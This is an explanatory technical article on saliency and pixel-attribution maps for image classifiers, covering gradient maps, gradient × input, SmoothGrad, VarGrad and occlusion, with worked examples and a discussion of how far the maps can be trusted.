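# Saliency maps for image classifiers: gradient and occlusion methods, and how far to trust them

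## What a pixel-attribution map is and what it is supposed to show

A pixel-attribution map is an array of numbers, one for each pixel of an image, meant to show how much that pixel mattered to one output of an image classifier. It usually appears as a heatmap laid over the image, with stronger colours for larger numbers. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists purposes proposed in the literature, including checking whether a model relies on the wrong features, finding faults in training data, and helping a radiologist decide whether to trust a diagnosis. These uses all require the map to depend on what the classifier has learned. In 2018 researchers found that some popular maps barely change when random numbers replace the learned weights, and researchers have continued to dispute what the maps are good for.

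The more common name, "saliency map", has two meanings. In the study of human vision, it is a map of where people look, which researchers check by recording eye movements. In machine learning, it is a map of what a model uses. The two can differ, since a person may look first at a face in a photograph that a classifier labels by its background. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines an attribution method as a function that takes a model and an input of *d* numbers and returns *d* importance scores.

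### From pixels to class scores

A colour image reaches the classifier as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network turns these into one number per class through a stack of layers. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights called a filter slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies the values under the filter by the weights, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern, for instance an edge between light and dark. Each filter produces a new grid of numbers. The ReLU function, max(x, 0), then keeps the positive numbers and replaces the negative ones with zero. Max-pooling layers shrink the grids by keeping only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. Later filters work on the grids that earlier ones produced, so they respond to larger and more complicated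 patterns, and the final layers combine the results into the outputs.

The maps in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) came from a network typical of its time. It had five convolutional layers, the first with 64 filters and the others with 256, and a last layer with 1,000 outputs, one for each class. It was trained on 1.2 million labelled images. Training adjusts the weights and biases a little at a time so that the outputs match the labels better.

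The output for a class is its class score, or logit. Scores can take any value, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a class is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all classes, so it depends on every score. For example, if a network with two classes gives an image a score of 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is 0.73. If a change to the image lowers the dog score to 0, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.88 even if the cat score stays the same. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues used scores when they generated images typical of a class. They based their maps on scores too.

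Most of the methods also need derivatives. The derivative of a class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel's value changes and all the others stay fixed. If the derivative is 3, raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the derivatives for all pixels in a single backward pass through the layers. In a network of filters, ReLUs and max-pooling, the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and the derivatives are the weights, as long as a change to the image is too small to switch any ReLU on or off or to alter which value is largest in any pooling neighbourhood. A change large enough to do either results in a different weighted sum.

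### Four questions about importance

"How much did this pixel matter?" can mean at least four things:

- **Sensitivity:** how would the score change if this pixel changed slightly?
- **Contribution:** how much of the score did this pixel supply?
- **Removal:** what happens to the score if this pixel or region goes?
- **Association:** does this feature go with the label in the data?

A toy bicycle detector shows how much the answers can differ. Let *a* be 1 if the front wheel is visible and 0 if not, let *b* be the same for the rear wheel, and let the score be 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). One visible wheel is enough for the full score of 1. In a picture with both wheels, the ReLU receives −1 and returns 0. It still returns 0 if either wheel fades a little, so the sensitivity to each wheel is zero. Removing either wheel alone also leaves the score unchanged, but removing both lowers it from 1 to 0.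 The wheels are interchangeable and together account for the whole score, so the natural way to divide the contribution is one half each. The formula doesn't determine association, which depends on how many of the other photographs in the collection also show wheels.

Real images behave similarly. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, point out that a bicycle stays recognisable when any single pixel is missing but becomes much harder to recognise without the pixels of a whole wheel. One number per pixel cannot represent both effects. In the toy detector, the two wheels' numbers must both be zero to match the effect of removing either wheel alone, but must add up to 1 to match the effect of removing both. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*,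 proved that none of five methods gives numbers that add up to the effect of removal for groups of every size, unless the model behaves linearly.

Sensitivity and contribution differ even when the model is linear. Ancona and colleagues give the example of two investments whose total value after ten years is 1.05 times the amount put into the first plus 10 times the amount put into the second. An extra dollar adds far more to the total if it goes into the second. But if someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the total and the second only $10,000. Each contribution is the input multiplied by its derivative, a quantity called gradient × input. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes an input as relevant on this measure if it is present and the model reacts to it.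 When the model is not linear, gradient × input is only an estimate of contribution. For example, it is zero for the bicycle detector when both wheels are in view.

In a photograph, the difference can move the highlighted area off the object altogether. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a picture of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. The red comb and wattle are the basis for the label "rooster", but a sensitivity map would mark the flowers, because changing those pixels to show the hidden parts of the bird would raise the score. Such a map is useful for deciding where to edit the picture, but misleading to a reader who wants to know the basis for the label.

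Srinivas and Fleuret argue that no map can fully capture both the score's sensitivity to each pixel and each pixel's contribution to it. To measure sensitivity, the map should stay the same from image to image wherever the network acts as one fixed weighted sum. To account fully for contributions, the map and the image together should be enough to recover the score. They argue that these requirements conflict because a weighted sum over *D* pixels has *D* weights and a bias, while a map has only *D* numbers. Omitting the bias seems harmless in a single weighted sum, but it matters more in a deep network, which has a bias at every neuron.

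### Features that a model uses and that say nothing about the class

Association is easy to confuse with sensitivity, contribution and removal, because "the model uses this feature" sounds like "this feature is a sign of the class". Haufe and colleagues show the difference with a small example. A target *Y* is predicted from two features: *X₂*, which is unrelated to *Y*, and *X₁*, which equals *Y* − *X₂*. *Y* could be the true brightness of a surface, *X₂* the depth of the shadow over the scene, and *X₁* the brightness that the camera records. The best model adds the two features, which cancels the shadow and leaves *Y*. If the surface brightness is 1 and the shadow is 0.4, the camera records 0.6, and the model's score of 1 consists of 0.6 from the recorded brightness and 0.4 from the shadow. Both derivatives are 1, and setting the shadow value to zero lowers the score by 0.4. The shadow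 therefore matters by sensitivity, contribution and removal, although it carries no information about the target. Deepening the actual shadow would not change the score, because the recorded brightness would fall by as much as the shadow value rose.

Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. In photographs, lighting, weather and objects in front of the main one could all be suppressors. The cancellation need not be exact. In a second problem from Haufe and colleagues, the two features have correlated noise, and the best linear classifier gives the irrelevant feature −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight of the relevant one, where *c* is the correlation and *s₁* and *s₂* are the standard deviations of the noise. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the factor is about −1.01, so the irrelevant feature's weight is slightly larger in absolute value.

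Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived what a range of popular methods return on a two-feature problem with correlated noise, and found that most of the methods gave the suppressor some importance. An earlier simulation study, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), describes a likely consequence, which is that a doctor who sees a feature highlighted that has no connection with the disease may wrongly decide that the model is untrustworthy. The map here is right about the model, which does compute with the feature, but the doctor has read it as a statement about the disease. It is hard to estimate how much suppressors affect maps in practice, and the effect may vary a good deal between fields.

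### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies equally to images. Wang and colleagues recount the case of a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful map for this classifier would highlight the snow, while a map that neatly traced the animal would look more convincing but misrepresent how the model decides.

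People may work better with the maps even if the maps don't show what influenced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is mistaken. Its users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had played no special part in the model's output.

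There is usually no correct map to compare an attribution map with. People cannot draw one, because anyone who understood the network well enough to do so would not need the method. Ancona and colleagues warn that people who judge maps by eye favour those that match their own expectations, possibly over maps that are closer to the network's behaviour. A map may also look odd because it accurately reflects a model that behaves oddly. Mathematics alone does not determine the correct map either, because a classifier gives one score for an image of many thousand pixels, and that score can be divided among them in infinitely many ways.

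A contribution is always measured relative to a reference point, so a rule for dividing the score still leaves that point to be chosen. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. They apply integrated gradients, a method that adds up derivatives along a path from the reference point to the actual input. It gives each input one half when the reference point is (0, 0), but gives the second input everything when it is (1, 0). Both answers are valid for their own reference points, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed.

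Researchers have therefore turned to indirect tests, such as deleting the highlighted pixels, randomizing the weights, or training on images with a planted feature. These tests can show that a method is unreliable more easily than they can confirm that it is reliable. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any explanation simpler than the model to fail somewhere, and they would rather measure how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs than collect more counterexamples.

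### Derivatives as explanations before deep image classifiers

Researchers used derivatives to explain individual decisions before applying the idea to deep networks. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010) observed that most existing methods ranked features for a whole dataset and could not explain a particular case. For a two-class problem, their "explanation vector" lists the derivatives of the class probability with respect to each input, evaluated at the case being explained. The sign of an entry shows whether raising that input would make the class more or less probable, and its size shows by how much. Simonyan and colleagues acknowledge the work as a similar technique.

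One of its demonstrations used handwritten digits of 16 × 16 pixels. A support vector machine, a type of classifier that draws a boundary between classes, learned to separate 47 twos from 53 eights. Because the machine gives no probabilities, Baehrens and colleagues fitted a smooth approximation, which disagreed with it on only 2% of the test digits, and took the derivatives of the approximation. For a typical "two", the vector of derivatives marked the strokes that would have to be added to make an "eight". Many of the marked pixels were therefore blank in the actual image. As in the example of the rooster and the flowers, the vector shows how to change the decision.

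A larger trial used 6,512 chemical compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures, and a model that predicted whether a compound causes mutations. Chemists already knew the effects of some substructures, so the derivatives could be checked against them. Nine of ten substructures known to cause mutations had positive derivatives, and all five known to counteract them had negative ones. This result is encouraging, but it tests the model and the method together. If the model had learned the chemistry badly, the vectors would have looked wrong even if the derivatives described the model accurately.

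Baehrens and colleagues also described where the approach fails. In their example, three clusters of points lie in a horizontal row, and the middle cluster is a class of its own. Only horizontal position determines the class, but the probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so every derivative there is zero and the method assigns the decisive feature no importance. Second derivatives identify the horizontal direction, but do not distinguish left from right. Where the probability is flat, they are also zero, so they cannot identify any relevant feature.

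## Simonyan's gradient map (2013)

In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues used derivatives to explain how a deep network classified photographs. They wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the score of a chosen class. Their gradient map needs only the trained network and one backward pass. Many later methods were designed to fix its weaknesses.

### From a linear model to a map

The method starts from a model whose weights a person can read directly. Suppose that the class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

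S(I) = w · I + b

Here *I* is the image written as a list of numbers, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the products. If one pixel has a weight of 5 and another has a weight of 0.1, changing the brightness of the first moves the score fifty times as far as the same change to the second. Simonyan and colleagues therefore treat the size of a weight as the importance of its pixel.

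A deep network behaves like this only near a particular image I₀, where a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the score by a linear function with the same value and the same derivatives:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The constant *b* equals S(I₀) − w · I₀. Simonyan and colleagues also interpret the derivative more directly. Where it is large, a small change to the pixel affects the score a lot. They expected such pixels to lie on the object.

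The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on the image and choose a class, usually the one with the highest score.
2. Compute the derivative of that score with respect to every input number in one backward pass.
3. Take the absolute value of each derivative.
4. For each pixel, keep the largest of the three values for red, green and blue.

For example, a pixel with derivatives of 0.2 for red, −0.7 for green and 0.1 for blue gets the value 0.7. For their published maps, Simonyan and colleagues averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph, because the network's predictions also came from ten such versions.

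Taking the absolute value hides whether a brighter pixel would raise or lower the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that this gave clearer pictures for photographs. They suggested this was because a white ball on a dark background would have positive derivatives and a dark ball on a bright background negative ones, although both are equally good evidence of a ball. The sign is more useful for handwritten digits that are always white on black, since a positive derivative marks a place where ink supports the class.

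Simonyan and colleagues used class scores, which do not depend on the other classes, rather than probabilities. They found that the typical images they generated for a class were less distinct when they used probabilities. Probabilities would also cause problems for the maps. With two classes, the derivative of the probability *P* of "cat" is *P*(1 − *P*) times the difference between the derivatives of the cat score and the dog score. A map based on probabilities would therefore mix evidence for the cat with evidence against the dog. It would also fade as the network became more confident, because *P*(1 − *P*) falls from 0.20 at *P* = 0.73 to 0.01 at *P* = 0.99. Scores avoid both problems, but a pixel that raises all class scores equally can stand out in the map without affecting the answer.

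### Finding objects with the map

Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps in the localization task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, a yearly image-recognition competition. For each photograph, entrants could name five classes and had to draw a box around the object for each. The network had been trained only on class labels, not boxes, so the team had to use the maps to locate the objects.

A map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as the face of a dog. Simonyan and colleagues therefore used GraphCut, an algorithm that separates foreground from background by colour, to extend the highlighted area to the rest of the object. They took the 5% of pixels with the highest map values as a sample of the object's colours, and the 30% with the lowest values as a sample of the background's. GraphCut then assigned every pixel to the foreground or the background, and they drew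 the box around the largest connected patch of foreground.

The method had a top-5 error of 46.4%, which is the share of test images for which none of its five answers was right. The winner, which had learned from boxes, had an error of 29.9%. Simonyan and colleagues' entry from the year before had also learned from boxes, but its error was 50.0%.

This is reasonable evidence that large derivatives tend to fall on the object, since badly placed ones would have given GraphCut the wrong colours. But it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from the map, because GraphCut could turn a few well-placed pixels into a good outline. Some of the errors probably came from the classifier, which left the correct class out of its top five for 17.7% of the images in a separate validation set. The improvement on the previous year's entry is also hard to interpret, because that entry used a different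 kind of classifier. A comparison with boxes drawn around the centre of every photograph would have helped, but Simonyan and colleagues do not report one.

The test is a weaker measure of faithfulness, because the boxes record where people see the object. Wang and colleagues point out that a method can pass by partly reproducing the input image. Such a method would outline the husky even if the classifier had relied on the snow, while a faithful map would fail the test because it would highlight the snow.

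### Sensitivity, contribution and saturation

The gradient map measures sensitivity: even in the linear model, it gives a pixel's weight *wᵢ* and not its contribution *wᵢxᵢ*, where *xᵢ* is the pixel's value. For a deep network, gradient × input estimates the contribution:

contribution of pixel i ≈ xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. They compared maps for a network trained on 64 × 64 pixel photographs and judged that multiplying by the input improved them substantially. Another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the score back through the network in shares. They showed that its basic form gives the same result as gradient × input if the network is piecewise linear and the shares account for the biases.

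Some of the improvement may come from the photograph itself. Smilkov and colleagues note that a sharp edge between black and white can produce an edge in the product even if the derivatives have none. Zero-valued pixels also never appear in the map. If zero stands for black, the map will not show a black ball on a white background, even when the network recognises the ball correctly. The colour that disappears depends on how the image is encoded. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average training image from their inputs, so for their network gradient × input would be zero wherever a pixel matched the average.

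Gradient × input also leaves out the constant *b* from the Taylor expansion, called the local bias. In a ReLU network, the contributions and the local bias add up exactly to the score, but the local bias can be a large part of it. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, in which classifying by the local bias alone was correct for more than 30% of the test images, compared with 1% for random guessing.

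Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give a two-input example in which the local bias makes up the entire score. It has the same formula as the bicycle detector, but the inputs can now be any brightness between 0 and 1:

S = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

At (0.2, 0.3), the ReLU's input and output are both 0.5, so the score is 0.5. Raising either pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.01, so the gradient is (1, 1). Gradient × input gives contributions of 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to the score. At (1, 1), as with both wheels in view, the score is 1, but the gradient and gradient × input are both (0, 0). Yet the two pixels produce the whole score, since it would be 0 if both were black.

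This is called saturation, when more of the same evidence no longer changes the score. As the two pixels brighten together, the gradient stays at (1, 1) until their sum reaches 1 and then drops to (0, 0), so the map goes blank just as the evidence becomes complete. Using class scores prevents the saturation that the softmax causes at high probabilities, but not saturation inside the network. Integrated gradients addresses this problem by adding up derivatives along a path.

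Gradient × input can also overstate an input's contribution. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). When *x* is 9.99, the output and the contribution of *x* are both zero. When *x* rises by only 0.02, to 10.01, the output is 0.01, but gradient × input assigns 10.01 to *x*, about a thousand times the output, and −10 to the bias.

Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) trained a network on artificial DNA sequences that belonged to the positive class only if they contained both GATA and CAGATG, so they knew which patterns a correct map should mark. In the one sequence they show, gradient × input missed GATA, while their own method, DeepLIFT, marked both. This example shows that the problem can occur in a trained network, but not how often, because it is a single sequence chosen by the inventors of a rival method.

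### Why the maps look noisy

Gradient maps of photographs are usually speckled, with bright points clustered loosely around the object and others scattered over the background. A few derivatives are so much larger than the rest that the map can look almost entirely black unless they are capped. Smilkov and colleagues cap them at the 99th percentile.

The speckle could be an accurate picture of a network that depends on scattered pixels. Smilkov and colleagues proposed instead that it arises because the derivatives fluctuate sharply when the image changes slightly. They altered a photograph in small steps until it matched a copy with faint random noise, recording the derivatives for one pixel at each step. All the images looked the same to a person, and the network classified every one correctly, but the derivatives changed considerably.

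Suppose, for example, that the score depends on the brightness *x* of one pixel as 0.5x + 0.001 sin(1000x). The sine term shifts the score by at most 0.001, but it makes the derivative swing between −0.5 and 1.5. The derivative at any one point is correct, but it is a poor guide to how a visible change in brightness would affect the score.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) give a theory of why derivatives might vary so much in deep ReLU networks. The derivative is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU on it is active, meaning that it passes on a positive number. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half of the neurons in each layer are active for any one input, and that a quarter are active for both of two different inputs. Half of the neurons that are active for the first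 input are therefore inactive for the second. A path through *L* layers that is active for the first input is also active for the second with probability 1/2ᴸ, so the two derivatives share only that fraction of their terms. In a network with random weights, their correlation is also 1/2ᴸ, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

Balduzzi and colleagues built networks that take a single number as input and have 200 neurons in each layer. With one hidden layer, the derivative of the output changed gradually as the input rose from −2 to 2. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to its neighbours. Residual networks, which have connections that skip over layers, were much less affected. With suitable scaling, the correlation between their gradients at different inputs falls roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers.

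The theory concerns the difficulty of training deep networks, and it applies to networks that have not yet been trained. Balduzzi and colleagues expect the shattering to decrease as a network learns. Their theorem also compares inputs that activate quite different sets of neurons, not two nearly identical photographs. Later writers have nevertheless applied the term to attribution maps. For example, *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting, presents averaging gradients as a remedy for "local gradient shattering".

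Evidence from trained networks suggests that depth is not the main cause of the speckle. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) measured the fine detail in the maps by their average spatial frequency and found that depth had little effect on it. Skip connections do not remove the speckle. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows a noisy map from an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with skip connections.

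The shape of the ReLU seems to matter more. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained otherwise identical convolutional networks, some with the ReLU's sharp corner at zero rounded off. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, rounding lowered the average frequency of the gradient maps from 0.390 to 0.202 on their scale. They conclude that the speckle reflects the network's own reliance on fine detail.

How a network is trained also has a large effect on its gradient map. Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images correctly after an attacker has altered them slightly. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, the score of a locally linear network can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. Training against such attacks therefore keeps this sum small, which favours a few large derivatives and many close to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity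 of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* proves a version of this for ReLU networks with two layers, and shows that adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 have sparse maps.

Since the same calculation gives cleaner maps for other networks, much of the speckle must come from the network itself. But as the sine example shows, a speck need not matter to the classification. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats it as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features or results from the method's limitations.

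### SmoothGrad and VarGrad

Smilkov and colleagues' remedy, SmoothGrad, is to add random noise to the image several times, compute a gradient map for each noisy copy, and average the maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + ε₁) + … + M(x + εₙ)]

Here *M* is the gradient map, *n* is the number of copies, and each ε is a new image of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In the sine example, the swings in the gradient cancel and the average is close to 0.5, the slope that matters for any visible change. The procedure also works with other gradient-based methods.

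Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses similar settings, with noise of 5% to 20% and about 50 copies. But the best settings vary. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tests methods on computer-generated scenes in which the relevant objects are known. SmoothGrad did best there with 300 copies and a noise level of 0.05, and its results depended strongly on both settings.

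The original evidence for SmoothGrad was visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 randomly chosen images and found the maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps, especially for objects on a uniform background. They acknowledge that the sharpening could have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. Averaging should also produce a cleaner picture whether or not the detail it discards is meaningful.

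Averaging changes what a gradient map measures. A plain map gives the sensitivity of the score at one image, while SmoothGrad gives the sensitivity of the average score over many noisy versions of that image. As Sarpong and Commey explain, SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of a different, smoothed model, provided that the average keeps the signs. If the derivative for a pixel is +3 in half of the copies and −3 in the other half, the signed average is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 3. The average of the absolute values measures how strongly the score reacts to the pixel, regardless of direction, and is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Simonyan and colleagues' average over ten crops also uses absolute values.

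The two-pixel example shows how SmoothGrad affects saturation. The derivative is 1 when the pixels add up to less than 1 and 0 when they add up to more, so SmoothGrad gives the probability that the noisy pixels add up to less than 1. The table shows the values, which are the same for both pixels, for noise with σ = 0.2 and a very large number of copies. The last column gives the variance of the derivatives across the copies.

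| Pixel values | Score | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

SmoothGrad therefore recovers some importance for pixels just past the threshold, but almost none at (1, 1), where the noise rarely moves the input into the region where the score still changes. More noise would do so more often, but the gradients would then come from images that look less like the original.

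Adding noise also produces pixel values outside the valid range. If a pixel is already completely white, half of its noisy values are brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range values, and estimates their proportion at up to 12.6% in a simple experiment.

Mehrpanah and colleagues regard the difference between the original network and the smoothed one as a loss of faithfulness. They estimate this loss by measuring how much a method changes the map's average frequency. SmoothGrad lowered the frequency by about a quarter (from 0.390 to 0.286) for their ReLU network on Imagenette, but by only about 6% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The measure is rough, since two maps can be equally fine-grained and still highlight different places, but it does show that the amount of detail SmoothGrad removes depends heavily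 on the network.

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, argue that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. Their Taylor expansion of the average contains the original gradient plus terms made of higher derivatives and powers of σ, with no separate smoothing term. But smoothing any sufficiently smooth function with Gaussian noise produces a series of this kind, so their result is compatible with Sarpong and Commey's. The series also describes ReLU networks poorly, because they have corners. At (0.6, 0.6) in the two-pixel example, derivatives of every order are zero, but SmoothGrad returns 0.24. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most networks are not smooth, and rely on the fact that smooth functions can approximate them.

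Their argument is more informative about VarGrad, which *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) describes as the variance counterpart of SmoothGrad. VarGrad uses the same noisy copies but returns the variance of each pixel's derivative instead of its mean, as in the last column of the table. Seo and colleagues conclude that VarGrad does not depend on the gradient at the original image. For example, if the linear model's score is 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, the derivatives are 3 and 0.1 in every noisy copy, so each derivative has zero variance and VarGrad gives neither pixel any importance.

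VarGrad therefore highlights pixels whose influence on the score is unstable, and these may not be the pixels with the most influence. In the two-pixel example, its value is largest at (0.6, 0.6), near the threshold. Seo and colleagues found that its maps of photographs were particularly sparse and similar in visual quality to those of other recent methods. On the CLEVR-XAI scenes, where the relevant objects are known, VarGrad was generally no better than SmoothGrad.

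## Occlusion: covering parts of the image and watching the output (2013)

A gradient predicts how a very small change to a pixel would affect the score. In the same year that Simonyan and colleagues published their gradient map, Zeiler and Fergus measured the effect of a large change instead (*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, 2013). They covered part of a photograph with a grey square and ran the network again to learn whether a classifier locates the object or relies on its surroundings. Occlusion addresses the question about removal, one of the four questions about importance.

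### The grey square

The network had eight layers and took images of 224 × 224 pixels. Zeiler and Fergus moved the square across each photograph. At every position, they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable label, and the activity in one feature map of layer 5, the last convolutional layer. A feature map is the grid of numbers that one filter produces, and they chose the map with the strongest response to the uncovered photograph.

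They show three photographs:

- **A Pomeranian with a ball.** The strongest feature map responded to the dog's face. When the square covered the face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball".
- **A car with writing on it.** The strongest feature map responded to the writing, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered the wheel.
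- **People with a dog.** The strongest feature map responded to the human faces, while the class probability depended on the dog.

The last two examples show that a strong response inside the network can have little to do with the answer, because the output combines many feature maps. The recordings also supported another method in the paper, the deconvolutional network, which projects a feature map's activity back onto the image. The activity fell when the square covered the region the projection had highlighted.

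Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the network locates objects. The effects are large, but three photographs are weak evidence for a general claim. Their maps also use probabilities, which depend on the scores of rival classes too. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) shows the effect of this in a photograph of an elephant whose three most probable classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps based on class scores looked similar for all three, but the maps based on probabilities showed that the network used the ears to tell them apart.

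In a second experiment, Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs. They subtracted the network's internal features for the covered image from those for the original, kept only the signs of the differences, and counted how often the signs disagreed between pairs of dogs. A lower count means that covering the part had a more consistent effect across the dogs.

| Covered part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
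|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, covering an eye had a more consistent effect across dogs than covering a random part, which suggests that the layer represents different dogs' eyes in a similar way. The difference almost disappeared in layer 7, perhaps because later layers distinguish between breeds. With only five dogs, the result for the nose is less certain. Eyes look alike, so covering them could have similar effects even if the network had learned nothing about how a face is arranged.

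### The formula and its cost

An occlusion map gives each region *R* the drop in the class score *S* when something covers it:

O(R) = S(x) − S(x with R covered)

A positive value means covering the region lowers the score, and a negative value means covering it raises the score. If the squares overlap, each pixel can receive the average value of the squares that covered it.

A 32-pixel square moving in steps of 16 over a 224 × 224 image has (224 − 32)/16 + 1 = 13 positions in each direction, so the map needs 13 × 13 = 169 forward passes, plus one for the uncovered image. A gradient map needs one forward and one backward pass. For squares that do not overlap, *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) gives the number of passes as 1 + (L/w)², where *L* is the side of the image and *w* the side of the square. Covering one pixel at a time would take 50,177 passes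 for this image, and *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) notes that such maps can take several hours per image.

Occlusion needs only the model's outputs, so it works on a model whose weights are secret. Each pass returns the scores for all classes, so the same 169 passes give a map for every class, while gradient maps need a separate backward pass for each class.

For a linear model, covering a pixel with zeros gives the same result as gradient × input. The two differ in a deep network because covering a pixel can switch ReLUs on or off.

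### Redundant evidence and the size of the patch

The two-pixel example, S = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), shows how occlusion handles saturation. The table gives the drop in score for three ways of covering the pixels, with black as 0 and grey as 0.5.

| Pixel values | Score | Gradient | First pixel black | Both black | Both grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
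| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At (0.6, 0.6), the gradient is zero, but occlusion still detects the first pixel because covering it moves the input far enough to leave the flat region. At (1, 1), the score falls only when both pixels are covered, as with the two bicycle wheels, so a map made by covering one pixel at a time would be blank.

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, found the same problem with a photograph of two zebras. Five well-known networks gave "zebra" a probability of at least 0.98. When they removed one zebra's head from the image, the probability fell by less than 0.01 in every network, and in one it rose slightly. Part of this stability comes from the softmax, but in some of the networks the class scores before the softmax did not respond either.

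It is harder to say how common such redundancy is. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 49 patches. They searched for the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the confidence of a VGG network, a widely used convolutional classifier, when the rest of the image was blurred or black. For 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough, at most about a fifth of the area.

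Shitole and colleagues report an average of about two non-overlapping sufficient regions per image, but their own breakdown suggests a lower average. Their widest search found only one such region in 79% of the images and two or more in about 18%, though it may have missed some regions. When an image has two or more, the network may still recognise the object after losing one of them. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes such photographs, in which a small patch is enough for the network to classify the object but removing that patch does not lower its confidence.

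A larger square can cover both copies of the evidence if they are close together, but not if they are far apart, like the two wheels of a bicycle. It also gives a coarser map and hides more of the background along with the object. Zintgraf and colleagues compared window sizes and preferred 10 × 10 pixels, because very large windows gave blurred maps. To their surprise, removing a single pixel also had a measurable effect, but the signs in the resulting maps were hard to interpret.

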